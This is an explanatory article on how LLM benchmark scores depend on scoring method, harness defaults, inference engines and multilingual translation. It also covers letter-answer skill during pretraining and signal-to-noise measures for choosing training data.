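Hugging Face tested benchmarks empirically before using them to compare training data in nine languages. Hugging Face's *Scaling FineWeb to 1000+ languages* describes how its staff trained 49 small models, each on 30 billion tokens of text in a single language, and ran 185 benchmark tasks on their checkpoints. They kept 96 tasks, which they named FineTasks, using four criteria:

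| Criterion | Measure |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | Rank correlation between training step and score, at least 0.5 on average |
| Low noise | Average final score divided by its standard deviation across repeated training runs, above 20 |
| Above chance | Best model's score minus the score expected from guessing |
| Stable ranking | Agreement between the models' rankings at successive checkpoints, after the first 15 billion tokens |

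A task with an average score of 40% passes the noise test if the standard deviation across repeated training runs is less than 2 points. A four-option task on which every model guesses, with an average of 25% and a standard deviation of 1 point, also passes, so the comparison with chance is needed to exclude it. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo and colleagues applied the same criteria to a slightly larger pool and kept 84 of 197 tasks.

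Results differed between languages even when the tasks were translated by the same process. xWinograd, a set of pronoun puzzles, worked well in Russian but failed the criteria in French. XNLI passed in six of seven languages. It failed in Chinese, where the text was garbled, and it had already failed before ZhangRC pointed out the problem. The staff tried four Chinese versions of the task, and only the one written by native speakers was reliable.

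Hugging Face used answer-text scoring to select the tasks because its small models hadn't trained for long enough to handle answer letters. It used letter scoring to compare finished models. No length correction was consistently best. When one gave steadier improvement and another less noise, the staff usually chose the correction that had worked for the same task in another language. For written answers, they recommend F1 over exact match, except in mathematics, because F1 is less sensitive to small changes in wording. In languages such as Thai and Chinese, F1 needs separate software to find word boundaries. Code that splits text at spaces would treat a whole Chinese phrase as one word, so a partly correct answer would get no credit.

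Letter scoring may have underrated some finished models. Sarvam-2B, built for Telugu, and Typhoon 8B, built for Thai, did well when they wrote answers but often scored near chance on knowledge and reasoning questions with lettered options. Hugging Face suggests that they either hadn't learned the lettered format or knew less because they had seen less English. Scoring the same questions by answer text would help distinguish between these explanations.

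*Global PIQA* scores base models by answer text, with the per-byte correction. For instruction-tuned models, the prompt lists the candidate solutions, the model writes up to 2,048 tokens, and software finds its choice by matching text. A base model's score is therefore not directly comparable with that of its instruction-tuned version. *Global PIQA* recommends the written version for most purposes, because base models can struggle with the other one when the prompt has no solved examples.

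### Separating language from knowledge

INCLUDE-2.0 is the broadest attempt to find out why scores differ between languages. Romanou and colleagues collected more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, mostly from local exams. They used GPT-5.5 to translate each question into English and to label it by the kind of knowledge it requires. On a sample, GPT-5.5's labels agreed with those of human annotators about 80% of the time. "Region-agnostic" questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. "Region-embedded" questions concern facts found mainly in local sources, such as traditional instruments. The instruction was always in English, so the comparison covers only the language of the question.

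| Model | Region-agnostic, original language | Region-agnostic, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9 | 72.1 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

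Gemini scored 5.6 points lower in English on questions whose answers don't depend on the region. Local knowledge can't explain that drop, and Gemini isn't weak in English, so the translations probably damaged some questions. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, and a question about Swahili grammar may have no sensible English version. On region-embedded questions, Gemini scored 11.9 points lower in English. Subtracting the 5.6 points leaves about 6 that could come from local facts being easier to recall in the local language. This is a rough estimate, since translation may do more harm to local terms than to mathematics.

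Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 16.3 points lower in the original languages than in English on the region-agnostic questions. Most open models had a gap in the same direction. Romanou and colleagues found that the share of regional questions a model got right only in English was as high as 57.5%. That share exceeded the corresponding share for region-agnostic questions by at most 5.8 points, which suggests that general difficulty with the language mattered much more than difficulty with local facts. Larger open models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that their language gap was smaller.

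Part of Llama's gap could still come from scoring. Models had to put their letter inside an English answer tag, and may have done so less often when the question was in another language. Romanou and colleagues wrote a strict extractor and a more flexible one for this reason. But their breakdown of response formats combines the English and original-language questions, so it doesn't show whether format failures were more common in one set than in the other.

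Checking the intermediate steps of a solution gives evidence that depends less on the format of the final answer. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* checked whether models used the right numbers from the problem, whether their intermediate results were right, and whether their final answers were right. Models did better at every stage in languages with more available text. An increase of one standard deviation in the measure of available text multiplied the odds of being right by about 1.4 for the starting numbers, 1.6 for the intermediate results and 2.2 for the final answer. The differences at the earlier stages suggest a real gap in ability. The larger difference in final answers could reflect accumulated mistakes, but also the more frequent failure to use the answer box.

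*Global PIQA* found large accuracy gaps between languages on its translated questions, which native speakers had checked. Gemma 4 31B averaged 88.1% in European languages and 60.5% in those of sub-Saharan Africa, or 84% and 47% after correction for chance. In Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, the best model scored 33%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The translation process also suggests, independently of scoring, that models don't understand Ekpeye well. Gemini models produced the first translations, and Ekpeye speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question, compared with 25 across all languages.

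The benchmark's locally written questions have two options instead of four, which makes scores on them harder to compare with scores on the translated questions. The best score in Lingala was 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. After correction for chance, the figures are 89% and 44%. With only 100 local questions per language, the 72% has a standard error of 4.5 points, so the 20-point drop is too large to be sampling noise. The local questions may be harder, though, and the researchers warn that their difficulty varies a good deal between languages.

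## How evaluation harnesses combine these choices

An evaluation harness sets the prompt, the solved examples, the scoring method, the extractor and the averaging, mostly through defaults that few users check. Two harnesses can therefore give the same model MMLU scores that differ by 15 points.

### The 2023 dispute over MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that its top model, LLaMA 65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face staff investigated by running eight models through three programs: the code released by MMLU's creators, which Meta had adapted; Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models); and the January 2023 version of the EleutherAI harness, which the leaderboard used.

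All three programs showed five solved examples, then the question with lettered options. The original prompt began with a line naming the subject. HELM kept that line and put "Question:" before the question. The EleutherAI harness dropped the line and added both "Question:" and "Choices:".

The scoring rules differed more than the prompts did. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM had the model generate an answer and gave credit only if the answer was the correct letter. The EleutherAI harness compared the probabilities of each letter followed by its option's text, such as "A. luster".

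| Model | Letter probability (original) | Generated letter (HELM) | Letter plus text (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

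Scoring the letter plus the text lowered the scores of the strong models and raised those of the weak ones, so the range of scores shrank from 38 points to 19. Falcon 40B came first only under this method, because it lost 3 points while LLaMA 65B lost 15.

Hugging Face didn't isolate the cause, but it may be that adding the answer text to the score makes an option's length and wording count again. Suppose a model gives the right letter, A, a log-probability of −0.4 and gives C −1.6. If the text after A adds −3.0 and the text after C adds −1.2, the totals are −3.4 and −2.8, and the software picks C. If a model could copy every option perfectly from the prompt, the text would add almost nothing to the totals, and the letter would still decide the answer. Falcon 40B may have been closer to that than the LLaMA models. The three weakest models scored near 25% by letter, which is about chance,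 so adding the text could only help them.

The two methods that use only letters gave scores within 2.4 points of each other. With identical prompts, HELM could never give the higher score, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. Falcon 40B still scored 1.3 points higher with HELM, so the prompt or another detail, such as the order of the examples, must also have affected the scores.

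Contributors to the EleutherAI harness then rewrote its MMLU task to match the original code, and Hugging Face began re-running the leaderboard's models. Matching the original code made the leaderboard comparable with published scores, although the same approach had not prevented the DROP fault. *Add files using upload-large-folder tool* includes later harness settings, in which the default MMLU prompt has the question, four lettered options and "Answer:", and the software compares only the letters.

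### One name for several ARC scores

Gu and colleagues found similar disagreements in published ARC-Challenge scores. In the next table, the number after each source is the number of solved examples in the prompt, and an asterisk marks letter scoring. The other scores use answer text, although the format used for the Mistral paper's figures is uncertain.

| Source | MPT-7B | RedPajama-INCITE 7B | Falcon 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
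|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard (25) | 47.7 | 46.3 | 47.9 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 paper (0) | 42.6 | | 42.4 | | 45.9 | 49.4 | |
| Mistral paper (0) | | | | 55.5 | 43.2 | 48.8 | |
| Falcon paper (0) | | | 44.5 | 54.9 | 45.9 | 49.4 | |
| OLMo paper (0) | 46.5 | 42.8 | 47.5 | | 48.5 | | |
| Llama 3 model card (25) | | | | | 53.7* | 67.6* | 78.6* |
| OLMES (5) | 45.7 | 45.3 | 49.7 | 78.6* | 54.2 | 67.3* | 79.3* |

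Llama 3 8B's two 25-shot scores differ by 18.4 points because they come from different formats. With only five examples, OLMES got nearly the same letter score as Meta, so the format seems to matter much more than the number of examples.

Between the same two sources, the score rises by only 8.2 points for Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for Llama 2 7B. Scores also vary between papers that use the same format and no examples. The Llama 2 paper puts Falcon 7B behind MPT-7B by 0.2 points, while the OLMo paper puts it ahead by 1.0.

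### Developers' MMLU scores compared with HELM's

In 2024, Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models on all 57 subjects and compared the results with the developers' own figures. They used the same five examples per subject for every model and had it generate a letter, because many commercial interfaces didn't provide token probabilities. These are some of the results:

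| Model | Developer's figure | HELM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.1 | 56.6 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 79.0 | 75.9 | −3.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight closed models scored lower on HELM than their developers reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored an average of 0.5 points higher than their developers reported, and among these only Mistral 7B's score differed by more than 1.8 points. Claude 3 Sonnet led Mixtral 8x22B by 1.4 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 1.9 points in HELM's.

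Part of the difference may come from HELM's prompts suiting the closed models less well. Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give only a letter, and they had to reformat the standard prompt for Claude 2 because its interface rejected it. Developers had also tested versions that outsiders couldn't use, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, or used more elaborate methods. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra with a method that involved step-by-step reasoning, and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4% from ordinary five-example prompting. With the same five-example prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

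### Defaults in 2026

The main harnesses still don't score these benchmarks in the same way.

| Software | What a standard run does |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI harness | MMLU: compares the probabilities of the letters |
| HELM's MMLU leaderboard | Reads a generated letter after five examples |
| Inspect Evals | MMLU: reads a written letter, with no examples and at most 16 tokens |
| OLMES | Runs letter and answer-text scoring with five examples and reports the higher score |
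| lighteval, as set up for the SmolLM3 model | ARC and HellaSwag: has separate letter, answer-text and hybrid tasks |

Users of EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness can change the evaluation method by adding a suffix to a task's name. The harness's *Prompt Formats* document lists four suffixes: "mcqa" for lettered options, "cloze" for answer text, "generate" for a written letter, and "cot" for step-by-step reasoning. For example, they can run HellaSwag as `hellaswag@mcqa` or `hellaswag@cloze`. In tests by Lee and colleagues, average HellaSwag accuracy was about twice as high with answer text as with letters, so choosing "cloze" over "mcqa" could roughly double a score.

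Other options change the prompt but not the task's name. lm-evaluation-harness's *Chat Templates* describes settings that wrap the prompt in a chat template, present the solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation, and add a system instruction.

According to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, HELM includes benchmarks such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA and has been in maintenance mode since June 1, 2026.

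Hugging Face's lighteval harness puts the format in the task's name. For example, an OpenEvals index lists Arabic MMLU as three tasks ending in "mcf", "cf" and "hybrid". Hugging Face's SmolLM3 configuration also defines per-token, per-character and PMI corrections for ARC. By default, lighteval includes no solved examples. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* tells developers to increase a task's version number whenever its data or prompt changes.

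Under the default *MMLU* prompt in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests for the Inspect harness, the model must write only "ANSWER:" and a letter. On 200 questions, GPT-5.1 scored 84.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0%. According to the documentation, Gemini tried to talk through the problem, which the scorer marks as wrong, and its run timed out after more than 100 questions. Five solved examples raised Claude's score to 54.5% but left Gemini's at 0%.

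The Claude score almost certainly doesn't reflect the model's knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model of the same generation, scored 93.0% on a selection of MMLU questions in tests by Wang and colleagues. The Inspect task's option that lets the model reason first and removes the 16-token limit would be a better choice for models like these.

### Differences between inference engines

The harness uses an inference engine, the software that loads the model's weights and computes its tokens. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared Hugging Face's transformers library with five other engines. It kept the weights, prompts and hardware fixed, ran one question at a time, and always took the most probable token. The table gives the difference between each model's highest and lowest scores across engines.

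| Model | GSM8K (points) | GPQA-Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 |

The DeepSeek model scored 61.9% with the engine Ollama and 78.5% with transformers, a gap of 16.6 points. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to two hidden defaults in Ollama. Ollama added a start-of-text token to a prompt that was already fully formatted, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable if they have already appeared. This hurts arithmetic because solutions have to repeat numbers, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the whole gap, so their effects probably overlap.

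Smaller differences remain after the defaults match. Engines add up numbers in different orders and round the results slightly differently. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the response may then differ too. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the spreads in the table equal 7 to 17 questions.

Rounding should matter less for letter scoring, because the software reads only one position and rounding can change the choice only when two letters are nearly tied. An extra start-of-text token could still affect every question. Pape and colleagues didn't test MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag.

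*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tests three models of about one billion parameters on six benchmarks, including MMLU with written answers. With random sampling turned off, the average absolute change in Llama 3.2 1B's results across 14 measures was 5.5 points with Ollama and 4.9 with LangChain, compared with calling transformers directly. LangChain used the same weights and engine as the direct calls, so its effect came from how it handled the prompt. No engine changed Gemma 3 1B's results by more than 1.0 point on average.

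The vLLM engine matched transformers almost exactly for Llama and Gemma but differed by 2.5 points for Qwen2.5 1.5B. After ruling out other causes, Masoudian and colleagues attribute the difference to rounding in vLLM's own code. An undetected default like those in Ollama could also explain it.

### Programming interfaces and chatbots

Users of a chatbot meet the model through still more software. The average gap of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues found between the programming interface (API) and the chat website includes a test of sycophancy with a gap of 11.9 points. The gaps were much smaller on the three benchmarks discussed here:

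| Benchmark | API | Chat website | Estimated gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 94.7 | 93.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 2.7 |
| HellaSwag | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 to 1.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.8 |

Only the MMLU gap was statistically significant. It was large enough to substantially change the order of the seven systems, whose MMLU scores all lay between about 92% and 96%. The correlation between their API and website rankings was 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

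The researchers tried to reproduce the website's behavior through the API by adding published versions of the hidden system prompts and changing the sampling and reasoning settings. None of these changes reliably eliminated the difference. Companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model runs on the website, so some of the difference may come from the weights.

### Averages, cut-offs and near-ties

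MMLU's 57 subjects have different numbers of questions, so its overall score depends on whether each subject or each question counts equally. If a model gets 90% on a subject with 100 questions and 60% on one with 1,500, the average over subjects is 75% and the average over questions is 61.9%. Gu and colleagues found that the choice usually makes little difference to the score across all of MMLU. OLMES averages over subjects to better represent the range of fields.

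An undocumented average can still prevent someone from reproducing a score. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) reported that averaging the subject scores did not give the leaderboard's MMLU figure. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard did average the subject scores, and closed the discussion without finding the cause. Some scores also cover only part of the benchmark. HELM Lite, a smaller leaderboard from the same Stanford group, uses five MMLU subjects.

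OLMES uses a fixed random seed to sample 1,000 questions from most benchmarks that have more than 1,500, including HellaSwag. For a model that scores 80%, this raises HellaSwag's standard error from 0.4 to 1.3 points. Gu and colleagues accept this because they expect variation from other sources, such as prompt formats, to be larger.

Long prompts may not fit within a model's input limit. If the software cuts off the beginning, it removes the instruction and some examples, and if it cuts off the end, it may remove the answer options. OLMES limits every input to 2,048 tokens, which affects only a few MMLU questions. The limit would matter more with 25 examples than with five.

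A start-of-text token marks the beginning of a document. Models trained with one, such as Gemma, may need it at the start of the prompt, and OLMES adds it for them. The Ollama results show that adding it twice can also do harm. lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* lists a space before the answer and a blank line between examples as the default separators.

When two options have almost the same probability, the batch size or the type of GPU can determine which one scores higher. Gu and colleagues considered counting such cases as ties but left that for later work. An evaluator could estimate how many answers might change on another machine by counting the questions with a very small gap between the top two options.

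### One method for every model, or the better of two

A leaderboard can score every model by one method or, as OLMES does, report the better of each model's letter and answer-text scores. A single method is simpler, takes less compute, and gives every model the same task. However, letter scoring leaves many weak base models near chance, and answer-text scoring lowers the scores of strong ones.

Applied to the 2023 MMLU results, the second approach would take the higher of each model's scores from letter probability and from letter plus text. LLaMA 65B would stay at 63.6%, and GPT-NeoX 20B would get 33.3% instead of 26.2%. The strong models would keep their order, and the weak ones would score clearly above the 25% expected from guessing. But Falcon 7B would come within 0.1 points of LLaMA 7B, which led it by almost 10 points on letter probability alone.

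Gaps between models also become harder to interpret. On ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B leads Llama 2 7B by 6.3 points on the Open LLM Leaderboard, where both are scored on answer text, and by 13.9 points on Meta's model card, where both are scored on letters. Under OLMES, the gap is 13.1 points, but this compares the larger model's letter score with the smaller model's answer-text score, so part of the lead may reflect skill with lettered options.

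Choosing the higher of two scores also introduces a small upward bias. If a model's true accuracy is the same with both methods and each score has an independent standard error of 1.2 points, the higher score will be about 0.7 points too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the model answers the same questions under both methods and tends to get the same ones wrong. Using both methods also takes nine runs instead of one for a four-option ARC-Challenge question.

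The higher of a model's two scores is a reasonable headline figure for someone choosing among base models of very different strengths. Someone asking how much more one model knows than another should compare scores from the same method. Publishing both scores serves both purposes and takes no extra computation once the software has run both methods.

*olmo-eval* (2026) describes a newer harness from the Allen Institute for AI, which also created OLMES. The harness makes the evaluation method harder to overlook by including the format and number of examples in task names, such as `arc_challenge:mc:3shot`. It also reports each score's standard error and the smallest difference it can reliably detect, and compares two checkpoints question by question.

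### A complete record

The next table gives a full record of one score, Llama 3 8B's 79.3% on ARC-Challenge. The score and evaluation settings come from OLMES, and entries marked with an asterisk are invented to complete the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 79.3% (929 of 1,172 questions), standard error 1.2 points |
| Model | Llama 3 8B, base model, revision 4f1c9e2* |
| Questions | ARC-Challenge, whole test set, data revision 7b30d58* |
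| Software | OLMES, letter-scoring task, code version 2e86a1f* |
| Prompt | "Question:" and the question, options labeled " A." to " D.", then "Answer:"; no instruction or chat template |
| Solved examples | The five hand-picked OLMES examples, with a blank line between them |
| Start-of-text token | One, at the start of the prompt* |
| Choice | Most probable option letter, no length correction |
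| Near-ties | No special treatment |
| Input limit | 2,048 tokens, no prompts cut |
| Averaging | Each question counts equally |
| Engine | vLLM 0.11.0, 16-bit weights, one H100 GPU, batch size 1* |
| Other method | Answer text with PMI, same examples: 60.0%* |
| Date | December 1, 2026* |
| Individual answers | Public file with the probabilities for every question* |

With the individual answers, other researchers can compare two models question by question, which detects smaller differences than comparing two averages. They can also apply a different scoring rule later without running the model again.

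Reporting a score from written responses also requires the sampling settings, the number of runs, the token limit, the stop strings, the answer extractor and its version, and the shares of responses that were cut off or had no readable answer. For a commercial model, Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date and all the interface settings, and repeating important tests because the provider may change the system without notice.

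Software can produce much of this record. The OLMES program can print a sample prompt and the fully expanded command before a run starts, and olmo-eval saves each run's configuration with its results. Most published work reports less. Pape and colleagues examined 2,257 papers that ran language models locally and released no code, and found that only 36% named the inference engine.

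## Following a model through pretraining

Pretraining a large model is slow and expensive. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model whose pretraining took about 47 days on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Developers can make only a few attempts at that size, so they test checkpoints and small trial models on benchmarks. A score that stops rising can reveal a fault in the data or the training code while there is still time to fix it. Scores from small models trained on different mixes of text help developers choose the mix for the large model. Developers also fit curves to small models' scores to predict how well a larger one will do.

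In each case, a change in the score is useful only if it reflects a change in what the model has learned about the subject. With letter scoring, it often doesn't early in pretraining.

### When a model learns to answer with letters

Gu and colleagues tracked the accuracy of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), on MMLU's validation questions during pretraining. Answer-text accuracy gave a useful signal early in training, while letter accuracy stayed at chance. Letter accuracy began to rise after about 400 billion tokens of training text, then overtook answer-text accuracy, which leveled off. Flat letter accuracy early in training therefore doesn't mean that the model was learning nothing about the subjects.

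A simple formula shows how the two curves can differ. Let k be the share of questions on which the model favors the correct option, and b the share on which it can connect its option to the right letter. If b doesn't depend on the question and the model otherwise picks one of four letters at random, then

letter accuracy = b × k + (1 − b) / 4

If k stays at 0.45 while b goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1, letter accuracy goes from 25% to 35% to 45%, although the model has learned nothing new about the subjects. A low b also hides progress. At b = 0, k could rise from 0.30 to 0.45 without changing the score, and at b = 0.5 the same gain would add only 7.5 points.

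This can lead a developer to choose the wrong training data. In the invented example below, mix Y contains more web pages with lettered quizzes.

| | Mix X | Mix Y |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the correct option (k) | 50% | 42% |
| Connects it to the letter (b) | 30% | 80% |
| Letter accuracy | 32.5% | 38.6% |

The model trained on mix Y scores six points higher, but the one trained on mix X has learned more. Ettinger and colleagues keep question-and-answer data out of the main pretraining stage partly for a similar reason. Such data has an outsized effect on benchmark results, which could distort comparisons between other data sources.

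Answer-text scoring avoids the problem because it doesn't use letters. Another option is to estimate b with very easy questions, such as Wiegreffe and colleagues' color test. If the model always favors the right color, k is 1 and its letter accuracy is b + (1 − b) / 4. A checkpoint that scores 62.5% on the color test then has a b of 0.5. If it scores 35% on MMLU, its k there is (0.35 − 0.125) / 0.5, or 0.45. This estimate assumes that the model handles letters as well on long exam questions as on short color questions, but it may do worse on the long ones. The estimate is also too imprecise to be useful when b is small. At b = 0.1, a one-point error in the MMLU score changes the estimate of k by ten points.

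The ability to answer with letters may also have inflated a published comparison. Ai2 announced OLMo-7B-0424 as "a 24 point improvement on MMLU". In the OLMES results, which use the better of each model's two scores, the earlier OLMo-7B gets 40.5% (from answer text) and the new model gets 54.4% (from letters), a difference of only 13.9 points. A likely explanation is that the announcement compared letter scores and the earlier model was still close to chance on them.

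### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A curve that stays flat and then climbs looks like what researchers call an emergent ability, a term Wei and colleagues introduced for language models in 2022. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts their definition, under which an ability to do a task from few-shot examples is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

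Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from how researchers measure performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarizes their argument that a model's chance of getting something right can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score seems to jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, exact match requires all of them to be right, and the model gets each one right independently with the same probability.

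| Probability of each token | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% |

The probability rises in equal steps, but anyone plotting exact match would see almost nothing until 70% and then a steep climb.

The OLMo curve needs a somewhat different explanation, because a letter is only one token. In the formula for letter accuracy, the jump comes from a rise in b, so it is poor evidence of a sudden gain in knowledge. However, the model may have learned to use letters quite suddenly. Switching to the probability of the answer's text can't rule this out, because any smooth curve it may well produce would only reflect that it no longer tests letters. A better check would be to follow the probability of the correct letter on very easy questions from checkpoint to checkpoint.

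Later studies found jumps that remain under continuous measures. For example, *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues, who concluded that abilities emerge when pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, reaches a tipping point. On a test with lettered options, though, such a jump could occur because the model has learned to answer by letter, not because it has gained knowledge.

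*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained from different random starting points to add numbers. The models' exact-match scores fell into two groups. The results still formed clusters when the researchers replaced exact match with a measure that changes smoothly, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers mixed invented biographies into web text. How well models learned the biographies changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mix, even when the researchers measured learning by loss.

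These results make it hard to argue that every jump is a product of the measure. But neither addition nor recall of biographies involves choosing a letter, so the results don't show that a jump in letter-scored MMLU is a jump in knowledge. The survey also reports the view of Krakauer and colleagues that neither a smooth nor an abrupt accuracy curve can settle the matter, and that researchers need to identify the mechanism inside the model. Wiegreffe and colleagues have begun to do this for letter skill by tracing attention heads.

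### Signal, noise and decision accuracy

Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints even when no new skill has appeared. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints of training. The questions were the same each time, so the variation isn't sampling error.

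They compare this fluctuation with the differences that a developer wants to detect:

- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by their mean.
- Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest final scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of compute, divided by the group's mean.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise.

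Suppose 25 models score between 36% and 44%, with a mean of 40%. The signal is 8/40, or 0.20. If a model's last checkpoints also average 40%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the noise is 0.8/40, or 0.02, and the ratio is 10. The best and worst models are easy to tell apart. But if the 25 scores are evenly spaced, neighbors in the ranking differ by only a third of a point, less than half the standard deviation, so their order is largely a matter of chance.

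Penedo and colleagues also call their noise test a signal-to-noise ratio, but a benchmark can pass it even if every model answers at random. Heineman and colleagues' ratio would be low for such a benchmark, because the models' scores would hardly differ. Penedo and colleagues also measured how well models keep the same ranking between checkpoints, but they didn't use this to select tasks because they found no reliable cut-off.

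Decision accuracy measures how well small models predict the right choice of training data:

decision accuracy = pairs of datasets that small and large models rank the same way / all pairs

Heineman and colleagues used DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 different sets of text. The 25 sets form 300 pairs, and choosing at random would get about half of them right. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone correlated only weakly with it. HellaSwag had little noise, but its scores were closer together than those on ARC-Challenge, which was noisier.

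Measuring noise this way takes little extra work, because developers save the checkpoints anyway. To see whether this noise reflects other kinds of randomness, the researchers trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with their data in different orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more across the final checkpoints also tended to vary more across these runs.

Adding questions doesn't always help. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the top 16 together had a higher ratio than the full set. Using a high-ratio subset also raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. They suggest that low ratios may point to flawed questions, since 10 of the 20 subjects with the most labeling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because chance would put about seven subjects on both lists.

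### From accuracy to bits per byte

Bits per byte is more sensitive than accuracy to small improvements because it changes whenever the probability of the correct answer's text changes, while accuracy changes only when a different option scores highest. Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with each benchmark's usual score. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the usual score and the second is for bits per byte.

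| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy (%) | Prediction error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89.0 → 92.0 | 4.3 → 0.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 → 44.8 | 83.3 → 95.0 | 9.7 → 2.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 21.0 → 64.6 | 93.0 → 93.0 | 5.3 → 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74.3 → 95.3 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.2 → 7.0 | 46.0 → 76.7 | 38.6 → 5.9 |
| Social IQA | 5.5 → 48.0 | 55.0 → 80.0 | 0.4 → 1.9 |
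| PIQA | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73.3 → 72.7 | 0.5 → 1.3 |
| SQuAD | 23.8 → 29.0 | 59.7 → 61.7 | 7.6 → 27.8 |
| Jeopardy (trivia) | 20.2 → 22.6 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 3.5 → 18.6 |
| AutoBencher (machine-written questions) | 15.9 → 31.3 | 89.3 → 89.3 | 0.2 → 4.5 |

The three measures come from models of different sizes. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is based on using models with 150 million parameters to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion. Prediction error is based on fitting a curve to models with up to 1 billion parameters and using it to predict the result of a model with 13 billion.

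On HellaSwag, switching to bits per byte raised the number of correctly ranked pairs from 223 to 286 out of 300, even though the signal-to-noise ratio rose only slightly, so the ratio is a rough guide to decision accuracy. On GSM8K, small models solve so few problems that choosing data by their accuracy was no better than chance, while choosing by bits per byte ranked about three-quarters of the pairs correctly.

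Prediction error fell on 73% of the 30 benchmarks tested but rose on the last five in the table. These errors are imprecise because each comes from one fitted curve and one large model. In the paper's separate test of checkpoint averaging, the bits-per-byte error before averaging was 8.4% on ARC-Challenge and 2.8% on SQuAD, compared with 2.1% and 27.8% here.

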